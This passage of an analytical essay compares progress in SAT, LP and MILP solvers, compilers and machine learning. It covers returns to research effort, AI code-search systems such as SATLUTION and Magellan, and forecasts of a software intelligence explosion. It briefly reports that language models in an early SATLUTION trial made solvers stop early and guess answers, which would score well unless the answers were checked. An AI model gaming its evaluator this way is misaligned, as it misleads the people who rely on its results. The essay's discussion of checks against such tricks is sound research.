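The gap arises because the simple ratio is reliable only in a steady state, which Stockfish had not reached. Using it assumes that the early growth of 55% a year could continue indefinitely. On the fitted values, growth in testing raises the pace of improvement by about 0.39 × 23% = 9% a year, while the growing difficulty of finding improvements lowers it by about 0.48 × 55% = 26% a year. The pace should therefore fall by around 17% a year at first. It would level off at 0.83 × 23%, or about 19% growth a year, when the two effects balance.

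The estimate for SAT solving probably has the same problem. The period Erdil and colleagues chose starts in 1997, soon after clause learning arrived and before Chaff, so it includes some unusually large early gains. If the simple ratio for SAT is too high by the same factor as for Stockfish, correcting a ratio of 2 gives an r of about 0.7. There is no particular reason to expect the same factor, but an r below 1 for SAT is more plausible than the published interval suggests.

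The Stockfish estimate doesn't quite measure progress per researcher either. A test uses computing time as well as a developer's idea, and one person can submit many tests. Neural network research outside the project also contributed to the jump in 2020, but the number of tests doesn't include it.

### When effort follows promise

Even with good records, it is hard to show that more effort causes faster progress. Stockfish's developers may run more tests because a new idea looks promising. Tests and progress would then rise together even if the extra tests achieved little, and the estimated effect of effort would be too large. If developers instead work harder when progress stalls, high effort will coincide with slow progress, and the estimated effect will be too small.

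For Stockfish, the number of tests does seem to have some connection with progress. A model in which effort has no effect fits significantly worse than one in which it does (p = 0.004). Erdil and colleagues also fitted both models to the first 80% of the data and checked them against the rest. The model that included effort gave the later data about 16 times the probability that the other model did. They chose the split so that the first part included the 2020 jump, because otherwise the comparison would have depended mainly on which model happened to allow for jumps. But neither test can show whether effort causes progress or follows it.

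The usual remedy is to find something that changes research effort for reasons unrelated to how promising the research is. For example, a university might lend its idle computers to Fishtest over one summer because a building is closed. If progress sped up during those months, the extra tests would be the likely cause. Erdil and colleagues looked for a change of this kind and found none with enough data.

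The same problem affects solvers. The number of papers on first-order methods and the speed of LP solvers both rose, but part of the interest in these methods came from their early success on very large problems.

### Competition entries and compiler contributors

Entries in the SAT Competition measure effort more directly than published papers do. *SAT Heritage* (2020), a paper on a project to preserve old solvers, counts the solvers in each competition since the 1990s, more than a thousand in total. The field was once small enough for one enthusiast to run the available solvers on a personal computer.

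Entries are at least attempts to make a solver faster, but the count has flaws. According to the paper, some solvers appear more than once, because they did not change from one year to the next or because the organizers included them for comparison. One program can also enter in several versions with different settings. Entries can also represent very different amounts of work. A small modification of Kissat counts the same as Kissat itself, which drew on many years of development.

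Contributor counts for GCC and LLVM would need similar care. Many people who work on a compiler add support for new processors and languages, fix bugs or improve error messages. If their number grows, the count will rise even if the number of people working on program speed stays the same. Solver companies also employ people to write interfaces and help customers. The ideal record would be the hours and computing time spent on performance for each release, alongside the speedup on a fixed set of tests.

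There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of r for compilers, and the speed data yield one only with an assumption about how fast effort grew. At the 18 years per doubling of Proebsting's law, the simple ratio is above 1 only if effort grows by less than 3.9% a year. At Kapoulkine's pace of about 60 years per doubling, effort would have to grow by less than 1.2% a year. If effort on compilers doubled roughly every nine years, like the number of authors on SAT and LP, the simple ratio would be 0.5 at Proebsting's pace and 0.15 at Kapoulkine's. Those returns would be much lower than for either kind of solver, but the assumed growth in effort comes from solver research, not compilers.

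## Can AI systems find gains that researchers missed?

Solvers and compilers could be improving slowly because few good ideas are left, or because researchers haven't had time to find the ones that remain. AI systems that write code offer a way to test which explanation is right. If an automated search finds large gains in code that experts have tuned for decades, those gains were available all along. Finding no gains would be weaker evidence that few ideas are left, because the search might be poor.

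AI systems have found real but modest gains so far. The best-documented gain in SAT solving equals about two years of ordinary progress, and the best gain in the speed of compiled programs equals about half a year. Most of the changes retune or recombine known techniques.

### How the search works

In 2023, Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaDev found slightly shorter machine code for sorting a few numbers. It used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score. LLVM's developers added the routines to their standard C++ library. Most later systems instead use a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text and code and can write both.

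The best known of these is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it has two main parts, a generator that proposes programs and an evaluator that scores them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop in more detail:

1. A programmer supplies instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator.
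2. The language model receives some of the stored versions and proposes a change.
3. The system compiles the new version and checks that it works correctly.
4. The evaluator runs it on benchmark problems and gives it a score.
5. The system stores the best correct versions, and the next round starts from them.

The system also keeps some versions that differ a lot from the leaders, because a weaker design may have more room to improve.

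For example, suppose the aim is to make compiled programs smaller by improving the rule for when to inline a function. The first rule might be never to inline. The model generates a rule that inlines any function shorter than ten instructions, and the programs shrink by 2%. In the next round, it extends the rule to functions of any length that the program calls from only one place. The compiler can then delete both the call and the original function, because nothing else uses it. If the programs are now 4% smaller, the system keeps the new rule. A rule that inlined every function would score badly because the extra copies would make the programs larger.

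*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version of AlphaEvolve's loop that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so the loop does not depend on Google's own code. The benchmarks are separate algorithm-design problems, so these results don't confirm any of the gains in solvers or compilers.

### Rewriting a whole SAT solver

AlphaEvolve had mostly worked on short, self-contained pieces of code. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar loop to entire SAT solvers with tens of thousands of lines of code. Their system, SATLUTION, started from five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, including that year's Kissat. One language model planned the changes and another wrote them.

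Each new version first had to compile and solve 115 easy formulas. It then ran on a larger set of problems with known answers. If it reported a solution, the system checked that the solution satisfied every clause. If it reported that none existed, a separate program checked its proof. Versions that passed were then scored on the 400 problems of the 2024 competition.

After 70 rounds, the team tested the results on the 400 problems of the 2025 competition, which had played no part in the scoring:

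| Solver | Solved in the team's runs | Solved in the official competition |
|---|---|---|
| Best SATLUTION version | 347 | – |
| AE-Kissat-MAB (2025 winner) | 334 | 327 |
| Kissat-public (second) | 331 | 321 |

The next two SATLUTION versions solved 345 and 344 problems. SATLUTION doesn't appear in the official results, so its margin of 13 problems comes from the team's own runs. The team's computers seem to have been somewhat faster than the official ones, but the top three official solvers finished in the same order on both. If the team picked its best versions by their 2025 results, part of the margin is due to luck.

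The test problems were also not entirely new. According to Codel and colleagues, 184 of the 400 were new submissions, 116 were older submissions that the organizers had not used before, and 100 came from the 2022 anniversary track. But those 100 problems probably gave SATLUTION little advantage, because the developers of the rival solvers could have studied them too.

The process was not fully autonomous, despite the paper's title. The models often struggled without help, particularly with memory errors and wrong answers. In the later rounds, people chose the general strategy and left the programming to the models. The team had also written the checker and the evaluator by hand. Even so, 11 versions crashed on some problems, 4 failed the correctness checks and 9 were much slower than before.

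The search used about 90,000 hours of processor time, which Yu and colleagues price at $9,000 to $13,500. The language models cost about $1,900 more. These figures exclude the team's own time and the decades of work behind the five original solvers.

### New ideas or old ones?

Most of what SATLUTION added was already familiar to researchers. In the first five to ten rounds, it improved quickly by making obvious changes, such as combining the strengths of the original solvers. Several later changes used a "bandit", a routine that tries different settings during a run and increasingly uses the ones that work best. For example, one bandit controls how much effort the solver spends on shortening clauses, which speeds up proofs but can slow the search for solutions. Bandits were already common in SAT solvers, and the MAB in AE-Kissat-MAB stands for "multi-armed bandit".

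SATLUTION also adopted symmetry detection, which one of the five original solvers already had. Human developers were pursuing the same idea, and the 2026 main-track winner also uses it. Other changes were more original, such as a more compact way to store the solver's list of watched clauses. But Yu and colleagues could not isolate the contribution of any single change, because the models had added more than 10,000 lines of closely connected code.

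The models may instead have drawn on published ideas that no leading solver had yet implemented. That would resemble the backlog of research behind CPLEX 6.5, though on a much smaller scale. In that case, the search would test how much known research remains unused rather than how many ideas remain undiscovered.

### The AI-edited winner

AE-Kissat-MAB, one of the 2025 winners, was only partly designed by people, although Yu and colleagues describe the winners as "human-designed". It is a modified version of Kissat, so people wrote nearly all of its code. Its developers, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), report in *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution* that the changes that set it apart came from language models. They used DeepSeek-R1 to analyse strategies, ChatGPT-4.5 to propose them and Claude 3.7 to write the code.

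Each of their three entries mainly changed a single function. AE-Kissat-MAB has a new version of the bandit that Kissat-MAB uses when it restarts its search. The other two entries changed how Kissat updates or rescales its variables' activity scores. Neither reached the overall top three, but one came third on unsatisfiable problems.

AE-Kissat-MAB officially solved six more problems than Kissat-public, but only three more when Yu and colleagues reran both solvers. Its improvement on satisfiable problems was more convincing, with an official PAR-2 score of 716, about half of Kissat-public's 1,397. It did slightly worse on unsatisfiable problems, so the new bandit may have improved performance on satisfiable problems by sacrificing some on unsatisfiable ones.

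In one respect this is better evidence than SATLUTION's larger margin, because the competition's organizers ran the test. It also means that the ordinary record of progress already included AI-written changes in 2025. In 2026 the SAT Competition created separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, which can no longer win the regular prizes. The regular winner therefore no longer shows whether these solvers are ahead. SAtRes reported the main winners of 2026 but not those of the AI categories.

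It is unclear whether Kissat's own developers have adopted any of the changes from either team.

### Integer programming and the problem of tuning

Branching rules are an obvious target in integer programming. When several variables have fractional values, the solver must choose which one to split on, and a poor choice can make the search tree much larger. Huang and colleagues describe strong branching, which evaluates several candidates and picks the one likely to bring the largest improvement. This usually requires solving extra linear programs, so a simple formula that gives similar choices could save a lot of time.

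Several groups used language models to look for such formulas. *LLM4Branch* (2026) and *BiFE* (2026) search for branching rules, and BiFE's rules run without a graphics processor. *Evo-B&B* (2026) also searches for rules that choose which node to explore next. *MILP-Evo* (2026) aims to automate the design of whole solvers.

An AI-written rule could beat a solver's default settings by a wide margin on one type of problem without containing any idea that researchers had missed. *LLMs for Cold-Start Cutting Plane Separator Configuration* (2024) cites earlier work that made the academic solver SCIP up to 72% faster on classic types of problem just by choosing better among the kinds of cutting planes that SCIP already had.

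A stronger test would compare the rule with a carefully tuned solver on a broad library such as MIPLIB. The strongest evidence would be a gain in a commercial solver, whose developers already test their changes on thousands of models. No vendor seems to have published such a gain.

In *Automatically discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025), Sun, Ye and colleagues report that their system, AutoModSAT, improved performance by 40% over the solver it started from and by 30% over the best existing solvers. It also beat tuned versions of those solvers on most of the test sets. If these figures hold up, changing the code achieved gains that changing the settings could not. However, the 30% improvement is hard to reconcile with the narrow margins in the SAT Competition and might reflect the choice of test sets.

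### Smaller programs from LLVM

Researchers began searching for better compiler rules before language models could help. *MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) replaced LLVM's rule for inlining with a small neural network. Programs compiled with it were up to 7% smaller than with -Oz, LLVM's setting for minimum size. The network also worked well on programs it had not trained on, and on later versions of its training programs. LLVM's main code repository includes the system, so this gain did reach the maintainers.

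Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Magellan*, gave AlphaEvolve the same task. Here the language model writes an ordinary C++ rule, and a separate tuning program can set the numbers in it. The compiler checks that inlining is allowed before it consults the rule, so a bad rule can make a program larger but can't make it wrong. Starting from a rule that never inlines, the team got these results on one of Google's search programs:

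| Method | Size reduction compared with LLVM's rule | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| Model combines 38 ready-made measurements | 4.27% | 1.5 days |
| Model writes the whole rule | 5.23% | 1.5 days |
| Model writes the rule, tuner sets the numbers | over 5% | about 5 hours |

The tuner helped because it could test many settings without rebuilding the compiler. It also reduced the share of failed attempts from more than 65% to 13%.

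The best rule also worked on other code, saving between 5.75% and 5.95% on four monthly versions of the same program and an average of 8.79% on more than ten other Google programs. The neural network already in use, which Google had trained about two years earlier, saved 8.52% on those other programs. Automated search found a substantial gain that LLVM's developers had missed, but the neural network already provided nearly all of it before Magellan.

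Magellan's main advantage is that it produces a rule people can read. The rule has 143 lines, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's, although LLVM's also has to serve other goals. Magellan's rule readily inlines functions that the program calls only once, and gives extra weight to calls with constant arguments. Compiler designers already consider both factors, so the search seems to have found a better balance between them rather than a new principle.

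### Faster programs were harder to find

Chen and colleagues then tried to make programs faster. They used the Clang compiler as the test program, with profile-guided optimization and other advanced settings already on. Their first search, with the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, stalled after 60 rounds with a rule that made Clang 2.4% slower than LLVM's rule did. A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, ran for 100 rounds, or about a week, and also failed to beat LLVM. It succeeded only when the team gave it the best rule from the first search, and the rule it then found made Clang 0.61% faster.

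This small gain may not carry over to other programs, because the team tuned and tested the rule on the same one. Some of the 0.61% could also be luck, unless the team timed the winning rule again. Running times vary by chance, and each round tried 40 settings. If all 40 were equally good and each measurement was typically off by 0.2%, the best would still look about 0.4% faster than average.

Magellan also searched for a better rule for the order in which LLVM assigns values to registers. The search ended with a rule that gives every value the same priority. The resulting code was 0.15% slower than with LLVM's elaborate human-designed rule, which suggests that the elaborate rule was adding very little on this program.

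The gains were larger in XLA, Google's compiler for machine learning programs. One task was to choose, from many equivalent versions of a calculation, the one that needs the least computing. Magellan's rule did this 7% better than hand-written rules. Another task was to divide a model's work among several chips, and after a week of search Magellan roughly matched the top entries in a public contest. Chen and colleagues call these results preliminary.

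It is unclear whether the maintainers of LLVM or XLA have adopted any of Magellan's rules.

### Compared with an ordinary year

The table compares three of these gains with typical human progress on similar software:

| AI-made change | Gain | Ordinary year of human progress |
|---|---|---|
| SATLUTION, compared with Kissat-public | 16 more of 400 problems (4%) | about 2% of problems or less |
| AE-Kissat-MAB, compared with Kissat-public | 6 more of 400 problems (1.5%) | about 2% of problems or less |
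| Magellan, speed of Clang | 0.61% | about 1.2% |

The first two rows use Kissat-public for comparison because it is probably close to the 2024 winner. The human rate for SAT comes from the 2021 winner's results on problems its developers had not seen, and the human rate for compilers is Kapoulkine's 13% over ten years of LLVM.

None of these gains is close in size to the jumps that came with Chaff and CPLEX 6.5. If improvements that large remain, these searches may not be good at finding them, because a radically new design usually performs badly at first and the loop mostly builds on versions that already score well.

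Two years of progress in a few weeks would still be a remarkable pace if SATLUTION could sustain it, but its gains slowed in the later rounds. Nobody seems to have shown that a second search of the same length, starting from its best version, would produce gains as large.

### Why scoring matters

Solvers and compilers suit this kind of search because a computer can test each attempt quickly and reliably. SATLUTION's evaluator ran two solvers on all 400 problems at once, using 800 machines, so a full evaluation took at most 5,000 seconds. All 70 rounds would fit into about four days. Decades of competitions had already produced benchmark libraries and proof checkers.

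The checks are essential because the search favors any change that scores well, even one that doesn't improve the solver. In an early trial of 20 rounds without the team's written rules, 7 versions failed and 8 were much slower. Some of the models' changes made a solver stop early and guess that a formula had a solution. Such guesses are fast and often right, so they could score well if the answers weren't checked.

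The choice of score also affects what the search improves. At first the team scored SATLUTION mainly by the number of problems solved, and it became better at unsatisfiable problems. After round 33, they added the PAR-2 score, and the search shifted towards solving satisfiable problems faster. They had left PAR-2 out until then to discourage tricks that would raise the competition score without improving the solver.

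Magellan's results show the effect of slow, noisy scoring. A few hours of search reduced program size by 5%, while weeks of search made Clang only 0.61% faster. Program size is quick to measure and comes out the same every time, but measuring speed requires running the program, and the results are noisy. Part of the difference may be that LLVM's developers had worked harder on speed than on size. But slow scoring alone would be a serious obstacle. If each of SATLUTION's 70 rounds had taken a month, as training a large machine learning model can, the search would have lasted almost six years.

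## Are solvers and compilers good analogues for machine learning?

Solvers are a better guide to how machine learning improves than to how fast it improves. After 2001, LP solvers sped up by about 12% a year and MILP solvers by about 22%, while the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard seems to fall several-fold every year. Much of the difference probably comes from the rapid growth of computation and research effort in machine learning. MILP solvers resemble machine learning most closely, and compilers least. Forecasters also use the solver figures to judge whether progress would accelerate if AI systems did their own research, but the figures are too imprecise to settle that question.

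Machine learning researchers have compared their field with solvers for years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) extended Bixby's record of speedups in integer programming and used it as a reference point. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared its results with published rates of improvement for LP, MILP and SAT solvers.

### How fast does training become cheaper?

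Training efficiency rises when a model of the same quality takes less computation to train. If a model took 600 units of computation to train last year and an equally good one takes 100 now, training efficiency has risen sixfold.

One early test resembled the solver comparisons. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 popular image-recognition models in 2020. The computation needed to match AlexNet, a model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, or by half every 16 months. The result depends on the target, much as a solver's speedup depends on the time limit. The gain looks small if an old method can reach the target with a little more computation, but on a hard target the old method might need an almost unlimited amount, so nearly all the improvement is attributed to better algorithms.

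Researchers make most estimates for language models by inferring a trend from the training computation, release dates and test scores of existing models, without rerunning any of them. *Algorithmic progress in language models* used this method on models from 2012 to 2023 and found progress of a factor of about 3 a year, the figure that later work usually starts from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year, citing a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, notes that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed a factor of about 4 in 2025, close to the older figure of 3.

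Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher number. They first combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, chosen because the models in each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168, so doubling the computation adds 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.116, to a model's capability. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching a year of that improvement with computation alone would take 0.297 ÷ 0.116 = 2.6 doublings, or about 6 times as much computation.

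The three generations give different estimates, though. LLaMA 2 alone gives a factor of 4 a year and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. The formula also assumes that better software saves the same proportion of computation at every scale.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures a slightly different rate, which is how fast the computation needed to match a given model falls once that model exists. Catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier, partly because developers can train a small model on the output of a large one. For each of several capability levels, the analysis tracks the model that reached it with the least computation between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. But the rates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold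 a year, and a reader of the full post objected that such results show the method is unreliable. Leaving out two models that the reader suspected of distorting the result lowered the average only to 44-fold.

| Estimate | Models from | Yearly gain | Range | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | – | 16 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | 8 months |
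| Ho and colleagues | up to 2025 | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 5 months |
| MIRI, catching up | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 | 2 to 3 months |

(The range in the second row is a later recalculation with more data. The range in the last row belongs to the analyst's forecast for the following year, which is centred on 20.)

All of these estimates share some weaknesses. The 3-times figure assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that without this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter that gives its author's personal views, describes that as potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". The estimates also miss much of the progress in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text.

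The author's own guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. A simple comparison of two models implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year, in the lower part of that range. Gpt-oss-20b used the same training computation as GPT-3 but did much better on a broad knowledge test. Even a doubling every year would roughly match Bixby's chained record for MILP solvers. That record shows their speed doubling about every 1.1 years from 1991 to 2007, and it probably overstates their progress.

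### Racing old models against new ones

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, came closer to a solver race by training an old design, the LSTM, and a newer one, the transformer, themselves. The LSTM is a network that reads text one word at a time. The transformer, introduced in 2017, can process all the words of a passage at once.

They began with a small transformer and undid one improvement at a time, measuring how much extra computation it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the new design was measured to be only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Tests that turn off one solver component at a time can mislead in the same way, because some of the benefits overlap. Adding published estimates for improvements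 they didn't test, such as better training data, brought the total to about 76. The older estimate, that efficiency triples every year, implies a 22,000-fold gain over the same period.

Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at larger scales. When the researchers set a stricter accuracy target, which takes more computation to reach, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 to 29 times. Extending that trend to the computation typical of notable models in 2023 gave these results:

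| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total gain (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Other changes they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The second row concerns how a developer splits a fixed training budget between the size of the model and the amount of text. The Kaplan scaling rule of 2020 favoured larger models. The Chinchilla rule of 2022 increases model size and text in equal proportion, and the difference between the two rules matters more as budgets grow.

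At a small scale of 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, the total gain over a decade may have been only 20-fold. That is about 35% a year, or a doubling every 2.3 years, which is within the range for MILP solvers.

If a method's advantage grows with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, transformers that use only part of their network for each word. Their advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year as developers spend more on training. Their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2, so yearly progress against that baseline is zero. Likewise, in the crate-loading problem, a solver that recognizes identical crates gains a larger advantage over plain branch and bound with every crate added. If users bought bigger lorries each year, that advantage would keep growing even if nobody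 changed the code.

The 352-fold gain is an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude of computation, so it could be far off. Researchers also know much less about scaling up LSTMs than transformers, and better settings for LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. But the two largest changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team varied the difference in scaling by 25% either way.

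Better data is the main rival explanation. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2, so a gain of 10 times a year would make it about a million times as efficient. As the Epoch AI newsletter points out, the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain that. Developers now filter their training text heavily and often add text written by other models. DistilBERT, an early example of a model that learned from another, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training computation, not counting the computation used to train the larger model. Gundlach and colleagues did not test different datasets, and they acknowledge that newer ones could matter more. They cite Patel and Han's September 2026 essay, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

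Both explanations are probably partly right. Better data more easily explains recent gains that came without much growth in training computation. Solvers have no real counterpart to better data, apart from the test problems developers use for tuning.

### Where the fields differ

A solver has to find the best answer and prove that it is the best, but a language model only has to be good enough. This gives machine learning developers more shortcuts, so solver speedups may understate how much room machine learning has to improve. Within linear programming, the first-order method PDHG is an example of what a looser standard makes possible. New models can also do things that no earlier model could do with any practical amount of compute. Efficiency ratios leave this out, just as average solver speedups leave out problems that the old solvers couldn't finish.

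Without a provable answer, however, it is harder to tell real progress from tuning to the benchmark. Even in SAT, where a program can check every answer, progress can look several times larger on problems that developers could study beforehand. Machine learning developers can train on material that closely resembles a benchmark, or contains it. Reported gains in machine learning should therefore be adjusted down by more than those for solvers, though nobody seems to know by how much.

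Testing is also much slower in machine learning. A run in the SAT Competition ends after 5,000 seconds at most, but training a leading language model can take months. Researchers therefore test most ideas on small models first. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has said that many of them "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". This should make progress in machine learning slower for a given amount of effort, and more dependent on computation, than progress in solvers.

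Algorithmic gains grow with problem size in most of these fields. LP solvers, for example, improved most on the largest problems. Solver studies time old and new versions on a fixed set of problems, while estimates for machine learning follow the frontier, where training computation grows about fivefold a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This growth makes algorithmic progress in machine learning look faster than it would on a fixed set.

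Progress is uneven in both kinds of software. CPLEX 6.5, which put decades of unused theory into practice, accounts for at least 22% of Bixby's MILP record on a logarithmic scale, and the transformer accounts for 72% of the total in the table above. Without the transformer, the other changes amount to a factor of about 9.5 from 2012 to 2023, or 23% a year. MILP solvers improved by 22% a year after 2001, which also excludes their biggest jump. The close match is partly luck, because the factor of 9.5 doesn't include better data, but it suggests that ordinary progress in the two fields may be more alike than the headline rates.

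Hardware matters more in machine learning than in solvers. The simplex method and SAT search gain little from extra processor cores, whereas neural networks consist mostly of large matrix multiplications that thousands of cores can share. If hardware stopped improving, machine learning researchers would lose more than solver developers, so the steady speedups in solvers are a poor guide to how machine learning would progress in that case.

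Research effort also grew at very different rates. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, quote Epoch AI's estimates for image recognition, which allow a rough comparison with solvers:

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Effort doubled every | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP solvers | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.1 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years (assumed) | 8.3 years | 3.5 |
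| Image recognition | 9 months | about 1 year | 1.4 |

The third effort figure is calculated from 1.4 efficiency doublings of nine months each, which take about a year. Image recognition improved about eight times as fast as LP, but its research effort grew about nine times as fast, so the returns to effort might be similar. The intervals are wide (0.8 to 2.4 for image recognition and 0.25 to 3.1 for LP), so the true returns could also differ a great deal.

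### Judging each kind of software

LP is useful mainly as an example of a mature field, where careful engineering still brings gains although the theory has changed little. Machine learning might look like this if its computation and staffing stopped growing and no new architecture replaced the transformer.

MILP has the most in common with machine learning. In both, progress comes from a few large jumps and many small improvements, the components interact, and harder problems show larger gains. MILP developers also find that new ideas help a shrinking share of problems, a pattern worth looking for in machine learning. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of r for MILP, so we can't yet use it in the debate about returns.

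SAT solver development resembles machine learning in that developers judge most changes by testing them, and competitions serve as leaderboards. But the SAT estimate that forecasters quote, an r of 3.5, rests on an assumed doubling time and is probably too high.

Compilers are a poor analogue for training because a compiler has to keep the method the programmer chose, whereas a researcher can replace an LSTM with a transformer. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is making a finished model run faster without changing its output. Compilers have improved slowly, which suggests that gains of that kind could become scarce fairly soon, but this is little evidence of how much better training could become.

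### When AI supplies the research effort

If AI systems do all the research on AI and the number of computers stays fixed, doubling the efficiency of the software lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same machines. This makes an r of 1, where each doubling of research effort doubles efficiency once, a dividing line.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and so two months. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, progress slows. The second doubling needs 6 papers from two systems, which takes 3 months, and the third needs 18 papers from four systems, which takes 4.5 months. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, progress speeds up. The first three doublings then take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and in theory progress becomes infinite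 after eight months. They call this acceleration a software intelligence explosion and expect physical limits to end it eventually.

In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below. The table applies this formula to some of the estimates for LP solvers and the chess engine Stockfish, assuming that the first doubling takes 30 days:

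| r | Basis | Length of fifth doubling | Gain after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Bottom of the LP interval | over 300 years | 4-fold |
| 0.8 | Stockfish | 60 days | 120-fold |
| 1.1 | LP, median | 23 days | 3-million-fold |
| 3.1 | Top of the LP interval | 5 days | unlimited after 80 days |

The LP estimate alone is consistent with anything from progress nearly halting to runaway acceleration. The table also shows that progress could be very fast for a year even if r is below 1.

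### How forecasters adjust the estimates

Eth and Davidson use Epoch AI's figures for LP, SAT and chess but give more weight to image recognition. They also roughly estimate that r would be about 4 for algorithms in general, based on Sherry and Thompson's median improvement of 28% a year and growth of about 7% a year in computer programming employment. They warn readers to be especially skeptical of this estimate. The 28% applies to problems of size one billion. The median is 15% at a size of one million, which would make r about 2, and 6% at a size of one thousand, which would make r less than 1. Most programmers also do no research on algorithms.

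Taking everything together, they put r between 1 and 4 under present conditions, and between 0.5 and 2 if computation stopped growing.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, set out the adjustments one at a time. Solvers play no part in the calculation, which starts from image recognition:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for training efficiency | 1.4 |
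| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't move on to larger scales | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

They treat the last figure as the middle of a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Combined with their other assumptions, it gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

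The estimate of r depends more on the adjustments than on the measurement. Without the two upward adjustments, r would be about 0.4 and progress would fade. Both have some basis, since more capable models probably do better research and post-training has clearly helped. But the factor of 2 for capability is an informal average of small experiments and studies of human productivity, and the factor of 1.45 for post-training is a judgement.

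### Three kinds of efficiency

The estimates of r also cover different kinds of efficiency. Training efficiency concerns the computation needed to produce a model, runtime efficiency the computation needed to use it, and sample efficiency the amount of data needed to train it. The number of AI researchers that a fixed set of machines can run depends most directly on runtime efficiency. Solver speedups are also runtime gains, since each run starts from a finished program. The image-recognition estimate is for training efficiency, and another figure that Eth and Davidson quote, an r of 1.6 for reinforcement learning, is for sample efficiency.

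They reply that developers can convert one kind of efficiency gain into another. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same budget can produce a better model, which may be worth more than a second copy of the old one. Different kinds of efficiency also seem to improve at similar rates. In image recognition, the computation needed to run a model of constant quality halved every 15 months from 2012 to 2017, close to the 16-month halving time for training. This reasonably supports treating the two alike in image recognition, but it is not evidence about r for language models that write software or plan experiments.

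### From slow growth to a sudden jump

In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, AI replaces each human researcher with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour. The number of authors in the solver record grew at most sixfold over two decades, so the record can't show how much work so many AI researchers would duplicate.

The model does allow for duplicated work. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress only 2.8 times faster, and having each one think 30 times as fast makes it another 5.5 times faster. The combined speedup is about 15 times, though the model uses a more conservative median of 8. This answers the objection in principle, but the penalty for working in parallel is itself an assumption, and the data on solvers are too limited to separate it from the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

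Training time could also hold up an automated research effort. If each generation of AI has to train for months before it can design the next, extra researchers may have to wait. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for example, they could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and use the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful model. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

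### Fixed computation

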